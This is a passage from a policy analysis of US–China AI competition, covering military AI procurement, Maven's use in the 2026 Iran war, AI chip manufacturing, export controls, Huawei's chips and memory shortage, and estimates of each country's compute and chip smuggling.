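The most detailed public studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the equipment was for autonomous vehicles or for collecting and analysing intelligence. Only 8 percent of the 273 suppliers they identified were on American export-control or sanctions lists.

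CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, used a larger sample of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers. But about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were "nontraditional vendors", firms without the usual ties to the defence industry. Most of these firms were founded after 2010.

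These results support both sides of the arms race argument. The Chinese military is clearly determined to adopt AI, and it can draw on many young private firms to do so. But a military that buys from hundreds of small civilian suppliers is adapting a general-purpose technology, much as the Pentagon is, rather than running a secret central project.

Both studies rely on notices that the Chinese military chose to publish, so the most sensitive purchases are probably missing. The number of contracts is also a poor measure of spending, because one notice may be for a translation program and another for a fleet of drones. The rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 is not a growth rate, because the two samples were collected in different ways.

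Chinese military researchers also use models that others have paid to develop. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. The version they used had 13 billion parameters, small even then.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The American military has gone further than China's in using frontier models. The GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models to the whole Department of War for tasks from paperwork to planning. The department is also introducing such models in battle management and threat detection, according to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*.

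The best-known military AI system is Maven. It began in 2017 as a project to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, using a kind of image-recognition software that is now old. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, shows satellite pictures, sensor readings and intelligence reports on one screen, helps to identify targets and matches them with available weapons. A language model can then summarise the reports or suggest options. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for directing fire.

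Maven had its largest test in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If fifty teams had shared the work equally, each would have had a little over an hour per target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes.

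One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. How far AI was responsible is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

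Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Human approval is limited reassurance, because a person with only a few minutes and an old photograph may approve almost anything the system suggests.

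Those who favour racing can fairly cite the war as proof that AI greatly speeds up targeting, but the war gives less support to the idea that the newest model decides the outcome. If the officials are right about Minab, the targeting staff needed a recent picture of the building more than a better model. The Congressional Research Service also found that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" in US munitions, as Mesa reported. Iran was a much weaker opponent than China, and a war in the western Pacific would test whether Maven still worked under heavy jamming, cyberattack and missile fire.

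### Who pays for AI

Private companies spend far more on AI than either military does. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet, which owns Google, $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Most of this was for data centres and the chips inside them. Together the three planned to spend about $500 billion in one year, more than ten times what the Pentagon wants for its AI Arsenal over several years. The $12.5 billion the Pentagon requested for other AI work is about 2.5 percent of the companies' total.

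The comparison is rough, because the companies' figures include some warehouses and ordinary computing, while the Pentagon's leave out classified programmes, but neither problem could account for a gap this large. In China, Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing and AI over three years. CSET estimated the whole Chinese military's AI spending in 2020 at $1.6 billion a year.

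The military is also a small customer for the companies that build the best models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion. The government therefore has much less influence over what these companies design than it had over what chip makers designed in the early 1960s, when it was their main customer.

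Armed forces use AI, but they do not pay for most of it or decide most of what companies build. On the evidence of who pays, then, the weak reading of step 2 is right and the strong reading is wrong. A hawk can reply that it makes no difference who pays, because commercial data centres can also run military models, and the Pentagon's plans for its Arsenal rely on them. That gives generals a good reason to care about the health of the American AI industry, but it does not make the industry's spending an arms build-up, just as building motorways that tanks could use in wartime was not one.

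### Which military uses need the best chips and models

Even a small amount of military spending on AI could matter greatly if it bought something that only the leader in AI can have. How much a lead helps a military depends on what it uses AI for.

The case for needing frontier models is strongest in **cyber operations**. An attacker looks for unnoticed flaws in the other side's software, and a defender tries to find and repair them first. A slightly better model may find flaws that a weaker one misses, so a lead of even a few months can be useful. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding such flaws. Searching millions of lines of code also takes many chips. The advantage of a better model fades as defenders repair their systems, but a government that has already broken into a network may be able to stay there.

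**Intelligence analysis** depends more on having many chips than on having the newest model. An agency that intercepts millions of messages a day needs many processors to translate, sort and summarise them all in time. A model from last year can translate most messages well enough. The best models help more with the hardest work, such as noticing that a shipping record, a photograph and a telephone call concern the same missile unit. Counting aircraft on a runway is much easier, and specialised image software has done it for years.

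AI's value for **planning** is harder to judge. A plan to move a division involves thousands of decisions about fuel, roads, ships and timing, and AI agents are getting better at long tasks like this. Hegseth evidently thinks the newest models matter here, since he set a 30-day deadline for deploying them. But an agent's plan depends on military records of fuel and spare parts, which are often wrong. Officers also have to check the plan, and soldiers have to rehearse it. There is no public evidence that a six-month lead in models has produced better plans in a real war.

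**Drones** mostly run on chips far behind the frontier, because they have little capacity for weight or power. An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts. A DJI Mavic 3, a camera drone that both sides have used in Ukraine, has a battery of about 77 watt-hours, which would run an H100 for less than seven minutes even with the propellers off. A small drone carries a processor that uses perhaps 10 or 20 watts and runs a compact program that recognises a tank and steers towards it. The drone cannot rely on a distant data centre because enemy jamming may cut the radio link, which is the main reason to put AI on the drone.

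Engineers use data centres to train drone software and simulate how a swarm might fight. Advanced chips help with this work, but it takes much less computing power than training a leading language model. Larger unmanned aircraft can carry more powerful computers, which future swarms may need. But for the cheap drones that both armies want in large numbers, batteries, motors and factories matter more than the best AI chips. China makes most of the world's small drones.

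## Who can make the most advanced AI chips

A cheap drone can fly on an ordinary processor, but training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of the most advanced AI chips. No country carries out every step in making these chips. China is trying to do every step at home, and has got much further with some than with others.

| Step | Who leads | China's position in late 2026 | What is hard to copy |
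|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States (Nvidia, Google) | Capable designers, led by Huawei | Software that developers already know |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | A few older-type machines a year | Light source, mirrors, suppliers |
| Manufacture | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, several years behind | Getting most chips on a wafer to work |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | CXMT, just starting | Stacking very thin chips without faults |
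| Packaging | Taiwan (TSMC) | Strong in ordinary packaging | Joining many large parts at once |

### Design

American companies lead in AI chip design. Nvidia supplies well over half of the AI computing power sold each year, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. Google entered the business as an outsider, which shows that a company with enough money and engineers can design a good AI chip. China has many such companies. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen of them are competing for space in the same Chinese factories.

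Nvidia's software is harder to match. Programmers have used its CUDA software since 2007, and the companies that train the largest models have spent years finding its bugs. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2018. The research group Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one. By June 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was running on the newest Ascend chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

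Chip designers also need software to lay out billions of transistors, and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate that market. The US government restricted exports of the software for advanced chips in 2022. Huawei wrote its own and has since released several phone processors designed without American software.

### Printing the circuits

Factories make chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine shines a pattern of light onto the wafer, other machines etch the pattern and fill it with metal, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times to build up layers. A finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, called dies, which a saw or laser cuts apart. Finer patterns fit more transistors on each die, and the smaller transistors use less electricity. Manufacturers name each generation of the process, or process node, after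 a size such as 5 or 2 nanometres, although no part of the chip measures exactly that.

ASML is the only company in the world that sells EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML shipped its first test machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until 2019. A rival with a full set of drawings would still need the suppliers, as well as engineers who can get the machine running again when it stops.

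### Taiwan, Arizona and Intel

TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is even higher. It makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Samsung and Intel are its only rivals near the frontier.

Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too, so machines alone do not explain TSMC's lead. TSMC has a higher yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A foundry raises its yield by processing huge numbers of wafers, finding out why dies failed and adjusting thousands of settings. Customers choose foundries with high yields, and their orders give those foundries more wafers to learn from.

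TSMC has moved part of this work to Arizona. Its first plant there began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. A second plant should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027. TSMC has committed $165 billion to the site and says it will eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below.

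TSMC's production in Arizona is small so far, and it is two generations behind Taiwan, where the company started making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. TSMC originally planned the first Arizona plant for about 20,000 wafers a month. The whole company processes about 1.3 million, many for older and simpler chips, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Arizona's AI wafers also have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, because the advanced packaging plants that TSMC and the American company Amkor are planning nearby will not open before 2028.

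Intel is the main American alternative. Its newest process, 18A, is in production in Arizona, but its best-known product is a laptop processor. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the company in 2025. TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin chips, which reached the market in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to make Feynman, the generation due in 2028, as well. Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla in Texas, but they are for cars and robots as well as data centres. If Taiwan's factories stopped now, American plants could replace only a small part of their output of AI chips.

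### Memory and packaging

An AI chip can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies beside the processor and connecting them with thousands of tiny wires that run through the stack. It is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips by the end of 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Logic dies, which do the calculations, made up 13 or 14 percent.

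SK Hynix had more than half of the HBM market in late 2025, and Samsung and Micron shared most of the rest. Micron is American, but it makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. To build an HBM stack, a factory grinds each die thinner than a human hair, etches holes through it, fills them with metal and lines it up with the die below. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of working, a stack of eight works 66 percent of the time and a stack of twelve works 54 percent of the time.

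Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory on a base with very fine wiring, and one bad joint can ruin all the good dies in a package. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package, which has made packaging more important. TSMC plans to increase the size of its packages from 5.5 times that limit in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

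China is relatively strong in packaging. Foreign companies have sent chips there for assembly for decades, so firms such as JCET and Tongfu have a lot of experience.

### What China is not allowed to buy

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence. In October 2022 the United States barred American companies from supplying equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and American engineers from helping to run them.

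American companies make many of the machines for etching, coating and inspecting wafers, but the United States could not cut off China's supply alone, because Japanese and Dutch companies make good ones too. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export controls in 2023. The Dutch rules cover ASML's EUV machines and its better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older method with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls in December 2024.

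Chinese chipmakers bought all they could before each rule took effect, and in early 2024 nearly half of ASML's machine sales were to China. The rules also have gaps. According to Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking dies, the United States restricts etching machines from the American company Lam Research, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell similar ones. The machines that bond one die to another are hardly restricted. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

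### SMIC without EUV

SMIC has done better with DUV machines than many people expected. A laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made on N+3, its best process. It measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). A second laboratory, TechInsights, had already identified the process in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

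The answer to the question in the paper's title is yes. The finest wires in SMIC's chip are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 in Intel's latest laptop processor, but this comparison is misleading because Intel's process is better in most other respects and can fit far more transistors into the same area. SMIC does worse in the performance tests. Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though some of that difference comes from Apple's design.

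SMIC needs extra steps to make these fine patterns. A DUV machine can print lines as close as about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. To get them closer, SMIC prints guide lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the guides, so that each guide leaves two lines behind. Doing this twice turns guide lines 130 nanometres apart into wires 32.5 nanometres apart. Further exposures then cut the lines to the right lengths, and every pattern has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres.

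The older machines are cheaper, but each layer needs more of them for longer, so a factory of a given size produces fewer wafers. Each extra step can also damage the wafer. If a process has forty extra steps and each leaves 99.5 percent of the dies intact, together they ruin about 18 percent.

SMIC can probably take this approach further. The STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that its next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly what TSMC achieved in 2020. The one after that might reach 164 million if SMIC moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, as Intel has done. Each step would be harder and more expensive than the last. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

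SMIC publishes neither its yields nor its capacity for advanced chips, and outside estimates differ. According to a February 2026 Nikkei report, summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), China as a whole made fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7-nanometre-class chips, presumably per month, and the government wanted 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had put SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as advanced and from factories running below capacity.

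### How many good chips come from one wafer

A die with a serious defect usually does not work, and a large die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre, A is the area of the die in square centimetres and e is about 2.718. Epoch AI supposes that a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. That implies a D of about 0.26. The table applies the same figure to larger dies, allowing for the ones that a round wafer loses at its edge.

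| Die area | Dies on a wafer | Yield | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 mm² (half of an Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| 665 mm² (half of an Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 64 | 12% | 8 |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, contains two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer provides enough dies for 25 chips. If the chip used a single die of 800 square millimetres instead, a wafer would provide only 8. The previous model, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, which works out at 7 chips per wafer. Huawei probably made its dies smaller to get more chips from each wafer. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

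A mature process might have only 0.1 defects per square centimetre, in which case the same wafer would provide enough good dies for 48 Ascend 950s. SMIC's defect density is unknown, but Tom's Hardware says its yields are below TSMC's, especially for large chips such as the Ascend. Manufacturers can use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so real output should be somewhat higher than the table's figures.

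Even the low estimate of China's capacity, 20,000 wafers a month, would then provide the logic dies for 6 million Ascend 950s a year, at 25 chips per wafer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026. Phone chips and rival designers take some of the wafers, and packaging ruins some dies, but the main reason for the lower figure is a shortage of memory.

### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

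The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The more powerful version, the 950DT, moves data to and from memory about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, but does roughly half as many calculations per second. Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at the low-precision arithmetic that companies use to run models. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so the difference per dollar is smaller.

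Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million amount to 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire made assumptions generous to Huawei and still put its output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

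Huawei has since moved faster than he assumed. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), it now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original schedule. But a launch date does not guarantee that Huawei can make the chip in large numbers, because each one still needs memory.

China has very little high-bandwidth memory of its own. In Epoch's estimate, only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, or 16 percent, contain Chinese HBM:

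- 750,000 use a slower, cheaper kind of memory
- 430,000 use Samsung memory from a stockpile, or HBM smuggled into China in 2025
- 240,000 use HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026

Chinese companies built up the stockpile before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the last of it in 2026. The smuggling figures are guesses based on unusual jumps in two distributors' sales.

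Estimates of China's own production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) vary widely. One guess, in AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, is that Chinese companies could supply enough for about 600,000 AI chips in 2026. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites industry insiders who said CXMT was still testing HBM3, which SK Hynix has sold since 2022, and was unlikely to mass-produce it that year. Epoch's estimate falls between the two. CXMT is advancing in ordinary memory. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that in September 2026 the company announced mass production of its fifth generation.

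The shortage of Chinese HBM should ease. Epoch cites a forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, compared with 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips will produce much more computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Epoch therefore expects Huawei to produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, it would reach only about 11 percent.

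Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Linking so many chips works well if the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips, but data crossing the whole system has to share crowded connections. Huawei has not published measurements of how well its system handles this traffic.

Huawei's longer-term plan, called LogicFolding, is to stack one logic die on another. Stacking fits more transistors in the same space without printing smaller features, and most of the tools for it are free of export controls. Phone chips come first because they are small and run cool. At the yield in the table, two phone dies would both work about half the time, but two dies of 800 square millimetres would both work less than 2 percent of the time. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030,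 two years after Nvidia is expected to stack dies made with a far better process.

### When China might have its own EUV machine

Most of these limits would loosen if China could make its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), the prototype still had not made any chips in August 2026.

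In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. The source produced 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's current machines use sources of about 500 watts and can expose around 200 wafers an hour. If everything else were equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would expose about six wafers an hour.

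Langdao Silex expects to sell its light source within three to five years, but an EUV machine also needs near-perfect mirrors and extremely precise moving stages. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are useless. Epoch AI expects nothing usable until after 2030.

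China's experience with the older DUV machines supports the sceptics. It began producing its own advanced DUV machines only in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). James puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the best-known Chinese model contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

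ASML took 13 years to go from its first test machines to mass production. China could be quicker, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. But its machines look very unlikely to produce more than a few demonstration chips by 2028, and mass production by the early 2030s would be an impressive achievement.

### Did the controls hold China back or speed it up?

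Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House, thinks the controls have worked because they have kept SMIC at about 7 nanometres and left Huawei falling further behind Nvidia each year. He also points out that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 without authorisation, so part of what looked like Chinese progress was Taiwanese manufacturing.

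Huawei's history is good evidence for his view. Before the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, and it and Apple were among the first to use TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The phone processor that the STEEL Team and colleagues took apart went on sale five years later, but its transistors are less densely packed than that process allowed in 2020. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept buying from the same factories as Nvidia.

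The opposing view is that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it lacked. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, writes that American sanctions handed SMIC a captive market. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter and its profit more than doubled. The article, from the state-run Global Times, cites observers who call the move to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. By comparison, TSMC's revenue was about $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

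Know-how is also spreading inside China. According to the STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its best processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, because the government told it to. Hua Hong expected to produce several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is paying to develop Chinese lithography machines and pressing SMIC to use them. SMIC would have had little reason to risk using them while it could buy whatever it wanted from ASML.

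In September 2025 Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (2025) took this as a sign that China had become confident in its own chips. McGuire thinks China was refusing weaker American chips to get better ones. His explanation fits the chip shortage better, since Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it. But a government can also accept a shortage for a few years to give its own manufacturers a market.

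It is hard to say how much of China's progress the controls caused. Beijing set up a large state fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year, well before the main controls. China is furthest behind in EUV and high-bandwidth memory, where the controls are strict, and closest in packaging, where they are loose. The controls may explain this pattern, but Washington also chose to restrict the steps that were hardest to copy, so China might have lagged in them anyway.

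Both views can be right about different periods. The controls have clearly deprived China of a great many AI chips so far, and will probably do so until at least 2030. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to learn every step of chipmaking, including some they would have been willing to leave to foreign companies. If a Chinese EUV machine works in the 2030s, American controls on chipmaking equipment will matter much less, and ASML and TSMC may face competition from Chinese companies that would otherwise have been their customers.

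## Who owns the computing power

Most of the AI chips that TSMC makes end up in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18 percent has gone to the rest of the world. The estimate relies on customs records, which track AI chips unusually well because nearly all the advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is rising and was 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

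Compute is growing so fast that a sevenfold lead may amount to only about two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the American stock grew at that rate, China has about as much compute now as the United States had 22 months earlier. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in the stock slows to that rate, the lag is about 26 months. To catch up, China would have to add compute faster than the United States does, and it cannot yet make or buy enough chips for that.

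### Why published shares differ

Other estimates of China's share range from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent. In May 2025, Epoch AI's sample of large clusters (groups of chips linked to work together) put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's performance and China at 15 percent. Epoch's later data on chip ownership put Chinese companies at about 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, used the same ownership data but measured shares by electrical power and got 11.5 percent.

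These figures can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Suppose the world has only 1,000 AI chips:

- 700 Nvidia B200s that American companies own and keep in the United States
- 60 B200s that an American company keeps in Malaysia and rents to a Chinese one
- 40 B200s that smugglers have taken to China
- 200 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei owns in China

A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and a 910C as 0.76. Tom's Hardware's figures for complete systems imply that each B200 needs about 2 kilowatts and each 910C about 1.5, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment.

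| What is counted | China's share in the example | Published estimate for China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, by location | 24% | 18% |
| Electrical power, by known owner | 16% | 11.5% |
| Performance, by location | 12% | About 10% |
| Performance, by known owner | 7% | About 5% |
| Performance, by user | 19% | None |

Counting chips overstates China's computing power the most, because a 910C does less than a third of a B200's work but still counts as one chip. Measuring electrical power also overstates it, since the 910C needs three-quarters as much electricity as the B200. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to comply with American export controls, has a similar effect. It does about 15 percent as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 but can draw 57 percent as much power.

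Performance is the best of these measures for comparing who can train large models, but it omits how fast chips can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, which matters a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that an H100-equivalent is based only on the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in operations per second grew 2.6-fold. The American lead might therefore look wider on a measure based on agents, since few of the newest systems are in China. But Huawei's Ascend 950DT would do better on a test of memory speed than on a test of operations per second.

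The cluster sample is harder to interpret. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only systems that Epoch could verify. But the sample also misses American clusters, so China's share could have been below 15 percent even if its total was higher than recorded. The figure is also 18 months old, and most of the chips sold since then have gone to the United States.

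Counts of buildings are the least useful measure. The Taipei Times (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. That would leave China with fewer than 543, but *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 there. It puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, or about 50 and 22 percent of the world total. These data centres also handle email, video and bank records, so the figures are a better guide to who can build and power data centres than to who has AI chips. Even for that purpose they are very uncertain, because published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

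### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The most detailed public evidence about a large Chinese AI data centre comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. Epoch used satellite pictures to measure its cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The campus has three zones of almost identical buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably do not contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

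Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. One picture shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others, coloured smears around the fans show that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that the racks are about 76 percent full, the rate reported for the area, and concludes that the three buildings use 170 megawatts.

The pictures cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch inferred them from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. It estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Even the top of the range would be only an eighth of that. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was already renting the equivalent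 of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023.

After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, Huawei's at Wuhu and VNET's in Ulanqab, so Horinger does not seem to be an unusually weak example. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a larger order, but the chips are 950DTs, each worth about half an H100. The cluster would therefore add about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Horinger has.

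Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then its power use would double, but its compute would grow by only about three-quarters.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and hidden clusters

Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which matter far more for China's total than for America's. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 10 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, which agrees with the customs estimate. China's share would be about 8 percent at the low end of the smuggling range and about 15 percent at the high end.

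The evidence for smuggling on this scale is indirect but comes from several sources. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth only $13.4 million, but C4ADS had a narrow set of records and counted only chips that the documents named.

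*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure refers to whole data centres, which need about twice the power of their chips, it would run about a million H100s. That is well above Epoch's central estimate but within its range, and the figure covers almost a year more of smuggling than Epoch's does.

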